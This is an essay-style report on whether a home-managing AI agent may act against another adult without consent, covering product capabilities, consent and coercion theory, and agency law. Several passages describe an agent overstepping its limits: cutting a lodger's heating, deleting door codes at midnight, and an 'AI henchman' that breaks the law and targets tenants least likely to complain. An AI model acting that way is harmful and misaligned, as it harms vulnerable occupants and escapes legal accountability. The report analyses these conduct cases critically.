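# Whether an AI that manages a home should ever act against another adult without their consent

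## What a home-managing AI can do to another adult

A home agent is an AI system that runs a home's devices, messages and accounts and can act without step-by-step instruction. It follows the instructions of an account holder, who may own the home, rent it, or just have set up the app. Other adults who live in or visit the home are affected when the agent changes a door code, turns down the heating or sends a message. This report is about whether a home agent should ever act against one of those adults without their consent.

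One example will serve throughout. Maya is the account holder, and one afternoon she tells her home agent: "get Daniel out by tonight". Daniel is the affected adult, meaning a competent adult, other than the account holder, whose will or interests the action goes against. He does not want to go. Who he is varies:

- Daniel is a tenant. He pays rent under an agreement that gives him the right to live there, and in many places only a court process can remove him against his will.
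- Daniel is a lodger. He rents a room in the home where Maya also lives, usually with weaker legal protection than a tenant has.
- Daniel is an overstaying guest. Maya invited him for a weekend three weeks ago.
- Daniel is an ex-partner, and a court has ordered him to stay away from Maya and from the home.
- Daniel is an intruder. Maya knows his name, but nobody let him in.

Maya uses the same words in all five cases, and the agent may have little other information. When an account holder gives someone access to a lock, the Google Home app offers two categories, "home member" and "guest passcode", and neither records a lease or a court order. A tenant and a guest who should have left two weeks ago could therefore look identical in the settings.

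### What the products of 2026 can do

Heating is the easiest of the things Maya might want done. Google lets Gemini users turn a thermostat off, set the temperature of a named room and control heaters, lights, blinds and sockets, and it lists no confirmation step for any of this. Google asks users to keep household members in mind when they control shared devices, but this request doesn't limit what the assistant can do. Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, doesn't even need a direct command. The remark "it feels too cold" is enough to make it adjust the thermostat, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ expands to Samsung TVs, BMW cars, and more in 2026* (2026).

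Most confirmation steps apply to the front door, and nearly all of them are for unlocking it. August's *Integrating with Google Home* tells customers to speak a PIN to unlock the door, but they can lock it without one. Solity (2026), another lock maker, requires a four-digit PIN for unlocking through Alexa. When Amazon introduced that feature, Consumer Reports noted that it was off by default and that three wrong PINs would disable it. Google's Gemini phone app will not unlock doors and sends the user to the Google Home app instead. Locking is less restricted, and Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists "lock all the doors" as a suggested command. These restrictions vary by maker. Nuki tells its customers that since the switch to Gemini they can neither lock nor unlock by voice, because of a limit on actions that need a PIN, whereas Schlage allows both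 in Alexa routines, which are sequences of actions that a user sets up in advance.

These rules make sense against a burglar shouting through the letterbox, but they don't protect a resident whom the account holder wants to lock out.

Locking the door will not keep Daniel out if he has a code, so Maya would have to delete it. Google's instructions for this are a short series of taps in the Home app, ending in "Remove passcode", with no step at which the guest agrees or receives a warning. Hazazi and Shehab (2023), in *Exploring the Usability, Security, and Privacy of Smart Locks*, interviewed 29 people who had shared access to their smart locks, and only two found it difficult to revoke someone's access, though 13 had never felt the need to. Visiting friends and relatives in that study could typically open the door but could not see the access log or grant access to anyone, so a person in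 Daniel's position could not have restored his own access. In Google's instructions a person makes these taps, not Gemini, but an agent able to operate apps on Maya's phone could make the same ones. The account is also gaining more control over the door, as Alexander (2026), in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, announced keyless entry that November.

Cameras let the agent observe Daniel, and what they detect can now trigger its actions. Subscribers to Google's top plan can ask aloud what happened in the home that day and get a spoken summary, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Since March 2026 they have also been able to search live video, according to Google's release notes (2026). Business Standard's *Amazon unveils five new Alexa-powered Echo devices for home* reported that Amazon's newest speaker with a camera lets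 an owner check a room remotely through the Alexa app. The larger change, described in Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (2026), is that a user can now describe an event in ordinary language, choose which cameras look for it, and have it trigger other devices in the home.

Gemini can broadcast announcements to the speakers in the house, and Alexa+ can talk to people on the doorstep. TecnoAndroid's *Alexa Plus ora nei Citofoni Ring* describes a doorbell service, in early access in the United States and Canada, that infers why a visitor has come from their clothing, gestures and objects, and answers for the absent owner. Amazon concedes that the service can get this wrong and might mistake a friend who drops in after work for a delivery driver.

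Emergency calling is the least documented of these powers. SecurityInfoWatch's *At CES 2026, Ring and Amazon Push Security Into the Background* (2026) describes the closest case, a feature from Ring, Amazon's camera business. Software assesses where a person is and how they are behaving, then speaks a warning to them. For customers who pay for a guard service, a live agent reviews the event while the warning plays, so the software acts before the agent has reviewed it. Google warns users not to rely on its home controls for anything critical to safety or security.

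None of these products, as their makers describe them, would do everything Maya's instruction might call for. But most of the necessary functions exist, and since May 2026 Google's voice assistant has been better at carrying out several steps from a single spoken request.

### Four degrees of involvement

An agent can play a small or large part in getting Daniel out. It may only advise Maya. If she asks what she is allowed to do, for example, it may explain that a tenant has rights a weekend guest lacks. It may also help her prepare, for instance by drafting a notice that she reads, corrects and then sends or throws away. Bad advice or a bad draft can hurt Daniel, but only if Maya acts on it.

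Carrying out a decision is different because the agent itself changes something in Daniel's life. Suppose Maya decides that his code should stop working at six o'clock on Friday, and the agent deletes it then. She has chosen the person, the means and the time. An agent that also makes the decision acts on much less instruction from her.

The order "Get Daniel out by tonight" leaves most of the decisions to the agent. Maya has set a goal and a deadline, but she has not said whether to send Daniel a polite text, switch off his radiator, cancel his code or ring the police, and that choice is almost all that matters to Daniel.

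Standing automations are harder to classify. Google's *bring home the magic of gemini* suggests typing "Lock the doors and turn off the lights at bedtime", which leaves the software nothing to judge except the time. If the rule instead says "when Daniel goes out", the software must identify who left from a camera image. Maya made the rule, but she did not decide that it applied tonight. If the software mistakes her brother for Daniel, it will lock him out even though nobody decided to do that.

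### Which actions are consequential

Only consequential actions need a safeguard, not everything that annoys Daniel. An action is consequential if it seriously affects someone's housing, safety, liberty, money or legal position, or is hard to undo. Three scales help in applying this definition. Severity is how badly the action affects the person. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore things to how they were. Time to remedy is how long the person must live with the effect before somebody does so. The table places six household actions on these scales. The placings are judgements, and some would change if the facts did.

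| Act | Severity for Daniel | Reversibility | Time to remedy | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimming the living-room light | Trivial | Complete | Seconds, at the wall switch | No |
| Searching camera history for his comings and goings | Slight in many homes, grave if Maya is tracking him | None: she cannot unlearn it | No remedy | Depends on the purpose |
| Sending him a formal notice to leave | Touches his housing and legal position | Maya can withdraw it | Days or weeks | Yes |
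| Turning off the heating in his room on a January night | Discomfort, or danger if he is ill | The setting, yes; the cold night, no | Hours | Yes |
| Reporting him to the police as an intruder | His liberty, perhaps his safety | Poor once officers are on their way | Hours to months | Yes |
| Deleting his door code at midnight while he is out | His housing and safety | Complete, if Maya agrees | Until morning or much longer, if she does not | Yes |

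The midnight lockout is the reason for keeping the second and third scales separate. Technically, it is one of the easiest acts in the table to reverse, since a new code takes a minute to create, and a designer who asked only whether the agent could undo it would judge it safe. But only the person who wanted Daniel out can create that code, and Daniel is outside at an hour when no court or advice office is open.

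Even a willing owner can be slow to fix a faulty lock. Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026) describes the writer's stay in a rented property where the smart lock failed with the guests inside and neither the PIN nor the inside catch would open the door. The fault was mechanical, and the owner and guests had no dispute about whether the door should open, but the owner still took more than 24 hours to sort it out. The guests could get out because they were on the ground floor. The writer pointed out that the same fault in a high-rise flat would have endangered life.

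Being hard to undo makes an act consequential only when the person has reason to care about the lasting effect, as with the camera search. Playing a song can't be undone, for example, but it isn't consequential. For acts of moderate severity, the answer usually depends on how long the effect takes to remedy. Ten minutes without heating is a nuisance, but a whole night may be more serious.

### Why assistants made for one user handle other people badly

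Much of the difficulty comes from how engineers build these assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "single-user assumption", under which the system organises information and authority around one primary user. The large language models (LLMs) underlying these assistants typically receive human input through a single "user" role. Training then rewards the response that suits that user, and commonly reduces people's preferences to one score, with no separate record of what each person wants. If Daniel says "don't lock that door", such a system has no natural way to represent him as a person with his own claim. It may attribute his words to Maya or ignore them.

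Their paper is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results. They searched for work published between January 2022 and September 2026, screened 3,470 records by title and abstract, and read 237 in full. They kept 48 of those and found ten more through Google Scholar and by following citations, for a total of 58 studies. Each study had to concern an assistant organised around one user, show at least one other person becoming involved in its operation, and link that involvement to an identifiable risk. The reviewers extracted 118 risk instances. Of these, 94 had empirical support from the study they came from, and 24 rested on argument.

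Only six of the 118 came from households and families, compared with 31 from workplaces and other organisations. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and the reviewers warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often things go wrong. The review is therefore good evidence about mechanisms but poor evidence about how common cases like Daniel's are.

The review identifies five ways an assistant can involve other people. People can share an assistant, as when Maya and Daniel talk to the same kitchen speaker. An assistant can deal with someone on its user's behalf, as when Maya's agent texts Daniel. Separate users can unknowingly depend on the same infrastructure; in one case, two people's sessions shared a data cache that did not distinguish between them. The last two ways need no action from Daniel. His emails and messages are in Maya's accounts, and microphones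 and cameras pick him up as he walks past. Direct involvement made up 100 of the 123 roles the reviewers counted, so researchers have paid less attention to bystanders.

The risks fall into five domains. Assistants attribute words to the wrong speaker or talk at the wrong moment. They pass one person's information to another. They coordinate groups poorly, for example by committing to a plan before everyone affected has confirmed they are free. They lose track of who has authority over what, sometimes accepting superficial signs of identity as proof of ownership. They also disturb relationships. People who shared an account used the visible history to monitor one another, and private prompts about a quarrel were used as weapons in that quarrel.

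Responses also fall into five areas: identifying participants and managing turns, enforcing boundaries around information and memory, coordinating what several people want, governing whom the assistant acts for, and supporting the consent and control of affected people. Researchers had built or tested a response for 32 of the 118 risk instances and had only proposed one for 70. The reviewers found no response for the other 16.

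The tested responses on authority mostly protect the agent's user rather than the other adults its actions affect. They tie the agent to its rightful user, restrict its access to what the task needs, require extra approval for consequential operations and keep records of who asked for what. One of them keeps the agent focused on its user's brief when the other party applies pressure. That is useful if a stranger is trying to talk Maya's agent into handing over her money, but the agent is also designed to resist Daniel when he stands at the door explaining that he has a lease. Of the five areas, only the last is about people like him, and the tested tools there limit what cameras and microphones capture. Chen and colleagues record proposals to let participants veto what an assistant suggests, but no tested way for an affected adult to stop an action.

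Daniel can use an assistant meant for the whole family and still have no say over what it does to him. Google's *gemini for home voice assistant* describes the assistant as built for the entire household, unlike the personal Gemini app. But switching a home to it switches everyone who lives there, with no way back to the old assistant, and household managers choose who may search the video history.

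### Four answers to Maya's instruction

One view is that the agent may act against Daniel only with his valid consent, which means that he agrees freely, has enough information, is able to decide, and agrees to something that covers the act in question. A second view treats the agent as Maya's instrument, so it may do whatever she may do as the owner of the home. A third requires the agent to stop before any consequential action until an identifiable person has considered the case and decided. A fourth gives the agent's own judgement the most freedom and lets it act without any person's decision when someone needs protection.

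## The view that the affected adult must consent

On this view, if Maya wants Daniel's door code gone and he says no, the code stays.

The view starts from what consent does in ordinary life. A neighbour who walks into Maya's kitchen uninvited is trespassing, but the same act is not wrong if she has asked him to dinner. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares the power of consent to magic, because people create and remove one another's rights and obligations merely by deciding to. Philosophers disagree about what consent changes. *The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd, 2024) examines eight accounts. On six, consent gives permission, so an act that would otherwise wrong Daniel does not wrong him if he consents to it. On the other two, consent only removes his standing to complain later, and the act may still be a serious wrong.

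*It's Good to be Autonomous* (Witmer-Rich, 2011) distinguishes three reasons liberal writers have given for caring about consent. John Stuart Mill thought that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. Joel Feinberg thought that a person is sovereign over their own life, even if they judge badly. Joseph Raz thought that running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. All three reasons support Daniel. He knows whether he has anywhere to sleep tonight, and the agent probably doesn't. Even if it did, he would still have reason to object to someone else's software deciding when he is warm and which doors open for him.

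People are more exposed at home than almost anywhere else. Daniel sleeps and keeps his medicine and passport there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that a landlord could search a smart lock's records for minor breaches, such as a visitor who stays an hour too long, or use the lock to shut a tenant out without notice.

Daniel also never agreed to live with the home agent, whereas Maya accepted the app's terms and can cancel it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the open question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it. A defender of the consent view answers that it should be the bystander's. Many people never consented to the state's authority either, but its defenders can cite elections and courts, which Maya's home agent lacks.

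### When pressure becomes coercion

An agreement that Maya forces out of Daniel doesn't count, so the view needs an account of coercion. Most recent accounts derive from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something, he credibly tells her that he will make her regret doing it, and she holds back partly for that reason. "If you're still here at eight, the heating goes off" fits this account if Daniel believes Maya and leaves because of her threat.

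Offers also change the consequences of a choice, so Nozick needed a way to tell them from threats. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer proposes to make them better off. The baseline can be what normally happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer to be treated as morality requires, so the proposal is a threat.

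A home agent could easily mistake a threat for an offer. Suppose it has turned off the lodger's radiator every night for a week on Maya's orders, and she now proposes to leave it on if he agrees to move out by Friday. An agent that learns what is normal from the household's history might classify this as a generous offer. But the lodger pays for a heated room, so Maya is threatening to withhold heating he already has a right to.

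Nozick's account does not cover the midnight lockout. If the agent deletes Daniel's code while he is out and tells him nothing, nobody has threatened him and he has made no choice under pressure. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that most philosophers since Nozick have concentrated on pressure and neglected an older idea, that coercion is the use of a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. Threats are one way to use such power, and grabbing or imprisoning the person is another. A lockout is of the second kind, since it keeps Daniel outside whatever he decides.

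*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that focus on the victim's situation from those that focus on the coercer. Accounts of the second kind are also more practical for a home agent, which has a record of Maya's commands and the devices she controls but cannot reliably tell how frightened Daniel is. However, both of Anderson's approaches treat coercion as something an agent does intentionally, and Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group to exert it. If Maya only said "get Daniel out" and the software picked the radiator, she may never have intended the cold room, and these theories do not fit the case well.

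Some pressure is legitimate. Maya might warn Daniel that she will apply to a court unless he leaves by Friday. This warning is not coercive on what Kiener calls moralised views, which hold that only an illegitimate proposal can coerce. On non-moralised views it may be coercive but justified, like a police officer's order to drop a gun. The two kinds of view differ less about consent, because those who hold non-moralised views often admit that they need a further moral judgement to decide when pressure invalidates an agreement. On Alan Wertheimer's moralised theory, a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in to it. Daniel's agreement to leave could therefore be valid if it followed a lawful warning. His agreement after the radiator threat resembles the standard case in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024), where a man agrees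 to hand over money to avoid a beating and his consent is invalid.

Blackmail is harder to spot, because the act threatened may be lawful on its own. Maya is allowed to report a crime that her camera recorded. But if she tells Daniel that the agent will send the video to the police unless he leaves tonight, Kiener's account of blackmail suggests that the pressure is improper because she ties the report to her demand.

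### The conditions of valid consent in a home

Daniel is a competent adult, so his ability to decide is not in doubt. The difficulty is with the other conditions of valid consent: freedom, information and scope. *Forms and conditions* (Simmons, 1998) excludes consent obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage.

A lodger depends on Maya for his room, and probably for his heating and internet connection. Kiener describes an argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask, because the guards control their surroundings. The comparison is limited because a lodger can leave the house. Dependence alone also can't make consent invalid, because then he could never validly agree to let Maya mend his window. A better test is whether he could have refused and kept his room, heat and key. If he could, his dependence on her probably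 wasn't what made him agree.

Leases often fail the information condition, and sometimes the freedom condition as well. The Stranger's *The Latest Trend in Apartment Living Hits Seattle* (2019) describes tenants whose building's owners were introducing smart locks, thermostats and sensors. The introductory note sounded like an invitation, but one tenant concluded that it was an order. A tenant who signs under such a note wants a flat, but her signature does not show that she wants the lock. EFF asks for informed, voluntary and specific consent to the use of lock data, and for the option of an ordinary key with no penalty for choosing it. Agreeing to a smart lock is stronger evidence of consent when the tenant could have had a key. New York tenants obtained that option in a 2019 settlement with a landlord who had tried to require smart locks.

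Consent can also be free and informed but not cover the act. Dougherty (2021) argues in *The Scope of Consent* that the scope of consent depends on certain evidence about how to interpret it. On rival accounts, it depends on what the person had in mind or what they successfully communicated. Woodard gives an example in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* of someone who lets a friend stay in her summer home while she is away. The accounts could have different implications for whether the friend may have a few people round.

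Suppose Daniel agreed to a hallway camera because parcels were going missing. Months later the camera films him leaving with a bag, and an automation deletes his door code. He never had a lockout in mind or told anyone he would accept one, and nothing he did suggests that he would. His consent to the camera does not cover the lockout on any of these accounts of consent.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way to write such limits so that a machine can check them:

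$$C = \langle H, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, T, \mathcal{E}, P \rangle$$

H is the person consenting, A the types of action they authorise, S the places, T the start and end times, and E anything they have explicitly excluded. P records whether the recipient may pass the consent on to another system, and defaults to "no". Daniel's entry for the camera would list recording under A and the hallway under S. Deleting a code or forwarding the footage to the landlord's system would fail the check. The weak point is translating what Daniel said into these six terms. An assistant built around one user might even record Maya as H.

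Daniel may also change his mind. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) lists a specific purpose, a time limit and a meaningful way to withdraw among the elements that conventional consent rules share. Withdrawal is difficult once an agent has divided a task among several services. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, another agent may carry on as though the consent still held, and other recipients may already have stored the data. Withdrawal is easier with a door code, because Daniel can stop the deletion any time before it happens, as long as the agent checks with him again just before acting. Developers want agents to interrupt people less often, and nobody has settled when agents should ask, but one more question seems justified when the act would remove someone's only way into his home.

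### The veto

The main difficulty for this view arises if the affected adult can withdraw consent at any moment. Eviction means removing an occupier who is unwilling to go, and an occupier who agrees to leave is just moving out. An AI that needs the occupier's consent at the time of the act can therefore never evict anybody. Thomas Aquinas, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, expressed the underlying idea when he held that nothing can be both absolutely coerced and voluntary.

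The ban on acting without consent protects a tenant with a valid lease, but also people who are in the wrong. A guest gives up his veto if he agrees to leave on Sunday, so an inconsiderate guest can keep it for as long as he likes by never agreeing to go. An ex-partner could stop the agent from carrying out a court order simply by disagreeing with it.

Maya can also use the theory of consent against Daniel. She agreed to let him stay for a weekend, so he is now in her house without her consent. If a lack of consent is a reason for her machine not to act against him, it is also a reason for him to leave.

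The objection is weaker than it seems in the case of the intruder, because a stranger has no right to come in and the agent does not need his consent to keep the door locked. The harder cases are people who are already inside or who live there, such as the overstaying guest and the lodger. Defenders of consent have four replies.

### Consent in advance

Daniel may have consented earlier, through his lodger's agreement. It might say that either side can end the stay with four weeks' notice, and that his code will stop working at noon on the last day. If he read this clause and could have rented elsewhere, his acceptance largely meets the conditions of valid consent. The clause specifies the act and the time, and it does not cover turning off his heating.

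But suppose the lodger refuses to leave at noon on the last day. If he was free to revoke his consent, he has now done so, and the agent no longer has it. If he was not, the clause works more like a promise, and a broken promise does not normally entitle the other person to use force. Someone who fails to repay a loan as promised still owes the money, but his creditor may not take it from his wallet. The two accounts on which consent only rules out complaint may describe the lodger best. He can hardly complain that nobody told him about the deadline, but locking him out may still be wrong.

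Some agreements also fail because of their terms. Simmons notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Where the law requires a court process to remove an occupier, the occupier's agreement to waive that process may also be unenforceable.

The overstaying guest probably signed nothing, and a list of house rules on the fridge is not consent if he never accepted it. Maya's best argument would be that he knew the passcode she gave him would expire on Sunday, so the agent does nothing he didn't expect when it lapses. But three weeks have passed, so she or her agent has presumably let him in since then, and he may reasonably think the old deadline no longer holds. He also didn't agree to a cold bedroom by accepting a temporary code.

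### What Daniel would have agreed to

A defender might say instead that Daniel would consent if he knew more or thought more clearly. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Giving her the transfusion seems permissible because she would consent if she were awake.

Enoch considers two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The second, which he calls the Transitivity Argument, is that if the transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because, say, she wants to go on living, then it is permissible because she wants to go on living, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

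He answers the Transitivity Argument by pointing out that the patient's reasons for agreeing to the transfusion could vary without changing what the doctor may do. She might agree because she fears death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, but in both cases she would consent. Similarly, several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it dissolves. He also imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion forbids the transfusion. Survival might be just as good for her, but most people will feel that there is some moral difference between the two patients, and the obvious explanation is that only the first would have agreed.

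Enoch answers the other objection by separating two reasons for respecting someone's autonomy. One is to avoid treating people in ways that conflict with their deepest commitments, and hypothetical consent can help with that. The other is sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are a person's own to make. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, she should pass it, even if he might have decided otherwise in other circumstances.

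The lodger is in the same position as Enoch at the dinner table. While his right to the room lasts, he decides whether anyone empties it or cuts off its heating, and he has said no. For the guest, hypothetical consent is unnecessary rather than irrelevant, because Maya decides whether he may keep using the spare room. Her argument rests on her own right, so she gains nothing by imagining a more reasonable guest who would have left on Sunday. Enoch himself thinks that appeals to what someone would accept if rational may be especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because they may already be about the reasons rather than the consent.

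Hypothetical consent is more useful when nobody has refused. If a pipe bursts in the lodger's room while he is on a flight, the agent can let a plumber in, but if he is at work, it should message him first. Enoch mentions another philosopher's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent someone borrowing it without asking. An agent with months of Daniel's messages might predict his answers fairly well, which would make it tempting to skip asking him. Enoch notes that people may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. Software that takes its instructions from the other party to the dispute seems even less suited to that role.

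### Losing the claim by doing wrong

Perhaps a wrongdoer loses the right to object. According to the Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight Kit Wellman*, the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman holds that criminal punishment is permissible if and only if the wrongdoer has forfeited her rights against it by culpably violating other people's rights, or at least trying to. Extending this view to removing someone from a home takes a further step, but it is easy to do so in the intruder's case, because he can hardly complain about being made to leave a home he broke into.

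The forfeiture argument is harder to make for a lodger who is two months behind with the rent. If he lost his job, he may not be culpable at all. If he spent the rent money on a holiday, he has wronged Maya and perhaps lost his claim to the room, but it does not follow that he has lost his claim to heating in January or to the belongings in his wardrobe. The argument is weaker still for the guest. His permission to stay has ended, so he has no right to the room left to forfeit, and overstaying is a poor reason to think he has lost his right not to be put out at midnight in freezing weather.

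Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense* that forfeiture alone never makes an act permissible. He holds that a culpable attacker loses his rights even against unnecessary but proportionate defence, and that the defender still needs a justification. If he is right, proof that Daniel had forfeited his claim would not by itself permit the agent to act.

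Somebody also has to establish that Daniel did wrong. Maya says that he hasn't paid. He says that he paid for a boiler repair and she agreed to take it off the rent. The agent can see her bank account, but the records fit both stories. Immanuel Kant thought that rights remain provisional where people dispute them and no judge has the authority to decide. Wellman's preferred, strong version of forfeiture implies that the guilty have no moral right to a fair trial, though they may have a legal one. But a trial is how people establish guilt, so this would help Maya only if she already knew that Daniel was guilty.

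### A rule for the machine alone

The most promising reply is to narrow the rule so that it restricts only the home agent. The agent may not carry out a coercive act against an affected adult without valid consent, but Maya, the police and the courts may do whatever they could do before. Daniel can then veto coercive use of the agent against him, but he can still lose his place in the home.

The agent could tell Maya how much notice the lodger is due and draft the notice for her to send. If he stayed after the notice ran out, the agent would not delete his code, and Maya would have to go to whoever can lawfully remove him. The agent could politely remind the guest that the weekend is over, or look up trains. If he ignored this, Maya would have to talk to him, or delete his code herself where the law allows it.

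Maya may ask why her software should refuse to do something that she may lawfully do by hand. One answer is that if she goes to the spare room to turn a guest out, she may notice that he has a fever and change her mind. But she can also delete his door code herself from another city without seeing him, so the rule gives little protection if she is determined. It is more useful against an agent that chooses a harsh way to pursue a vague goal, or an automation that she set up months ago and forgot.

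The case of the ex-partner is a more serious problem for the rule. A court has already heard his side and ordered him to stay away, yet the rule would forbid the agent to cancel his code until he agreed. Aquinas held that only the whole people or a public official could use coercive power. He made an exception for the head of a household, who could use lesser punishments, including blows, but few people would now want to give Maya that power over another adult. His general principle is still useful, because a court order is the kind of public decision he had in mind. Defenders of the narrow rule should let the agent act within the terms of such an order, which means conceding that a legitimate decision can sometimes take the place of consent.

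### What can replace a refusal

Consent can settle the arrangements that Maya and Daniel make while they are on reasonable terms, such as when a code expires, where the cameras point, and what the agent may tell either of them about the other. The agent needs no further authority to act on these arrangements, as long as it stays within their limits and stops when either person withdraws consent. Once Daniel refuses to leave, consent can no longer settle what should happen. He may still have to go, but the justification for making him go must come from something other than his consent.

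The decision about the lodger should come from someone who has heard both sides and has authority over both, since he and Maya each have a claim to the same room. In many places the law assigns that decision to a court. The guest's case is simpler because Maya's decision to end his visit may be enough to establish that he should leave. But it does not establish that he should leave tonight or that cutting off his heating is an acceptable way to make him, and someone still has to decide those questions with Daniel's circumstances in mind.

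## The view that the AI may do whatever the owner may do

Defenders of the second view think that Maya's decision is the only one needed. If she may change the lock, she may have it changed, and it shouldn't matter whether she uses a screwdriver, a locksmith or a home agent. They see the agent as an instrument, like a key, which works for whoever holds it. For longer jobs, they compare it to a hired manager, who collects rent, delivers notices and deals with locks on an owner's behalf. The law supports this comparison up to a point. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the general rule that an agent has authority to do anything the person who appointed him may lawfully do.

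A defender can add that the alternatives are insulting to Maya. She may have known Daniel for years, while the agent has only some settings and a few months of messages to go on. Requiring her to justify herself to an appliance in her own home would be paternalistic. It could also be dangerous, because if Daniel is the ex-partner and is on his way over, Maya needs his code disabled immediately.

An agent that refuses Maya may also be disloyal to her. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A home agent that refused Maya's lawful instruction because its maker feared bad publicity would be disloyal in a similar way.

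The charge of paternalism is the weaker of the two. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, and an agent that refuses to switch off Daniel's heating is protecting Daniel. It would be paternalistic to stop Maya from sleeping with her own window open in January. The charge of disloyalty is more serious, but lawyers have long worked on the question of what a loyal helper owes.

### What the law expects of a hired manager

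Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Both must agree to the arrangement, and the agent works under the principal's control. The agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated he should do. Instructions are rarely complete, so actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document sent by overnight mail but doesn't name a courier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

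The instruction "Get Daniel out by tonight" leaves almost all of the manager's authority implied. A human manager could reasonably infer that he should telephone Daniel or look up the notice period, but he would be unwise to infer that he may cut off the heating. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same difficulty in an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user has named a goal, and the agent has to work out which methods she has implicitly ruled out.

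The agent also has a duty of loyalty, which requires him to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. If he buys goods for $9,000, he may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. The duty does not oblige him to wrong other people on the principal's behalf, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues explain, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions. A promise to commit an unlawful act is unenforceable, and an agent who commits the act anyway is personally liable for it.

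A property manager who locks out a tenant on the landlord's orders can be liable for it, as a North Carolina case shows. Crenshaw's *Eviction Edition* recounts *Myers v. Broome-Edwards* (2024), in which a landlord filed several eviction cases against a tenant in 2020 and lost them all. The landlord then told his property manager to lock the tenant out, and the tenant's belongings ended up on the kerb. The tenant sued both of them, and the manager argued that only the landlord should pay because he had just followed the landlord's instructions. The court of appeals disagreed, because the state's eviction statute expressly makes agents liable too. It upheld an award of triple damages and legal fees.

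The comparison with a hired manager therefore weakens the argument it was meant to support. A manager may do what the owner may lawfully do, but he is personally responsible for anything he does beyond that, so he has a reason to ask whether Maya has a court order.

### What carries over to software

That reason doesn't apply to a home agent. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software cannot. A home agent has much of a manager's discretion but faces no penalty for deleting Daniel's code, whoever turns out to be right. Kolt argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, may fail with AI agents that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

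Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that nobody should apply agency law to software directly. They instead use it as a list of harms that engineering methods should prevent. One method is to control the interface through which an agent sends requests to another company's system, since that company can decide which requests to accept. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the threat of a lawsuit against a human agent. But they are mainly concerned with online commerce. A lock maker's system can reject a request only based on information it has, and Google's two categories of access include nothing about leases.

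Riedl and Desai also find that computer scientists have mostly modelled agents as a matter between user and machine, and have neglected third parties. Agency law gives third parties some protection. For example, someone dealing with an agent may need to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business. In the home, this would mean telling Daniel that Maya's software sent a message asking him to leave, and on whose instructions. That would be useful to him, but these rules developed for people who are choosing whether to make a bargain, and Daniel isn't making one.

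### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a remedy for the missing liability. They distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. A law-following agent serves its principal within the law and refuses illegal instructions. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal, but it breaks the law when this would serve the principal and the risk seems worth taking.

A henchman working for Maya might lock out only those disliked tenants who were least likely to complain. If Daniel's messages showed that he had no savings and was afraid of courts, the henchman would count these facts in favour of deleting his code. Making Maya liable for her agent's actions is not enough to protect him, because a henchman would include the chance of a lawsuit in its calculations.

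O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and to require developers to build agents that comply. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that design can control behaviour in advance, as a speed bump does, whereas a penalty works only afterwards. This matters in a lockout because damages paid a year later won't give Daniel somewhere to sleep that night. Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability.

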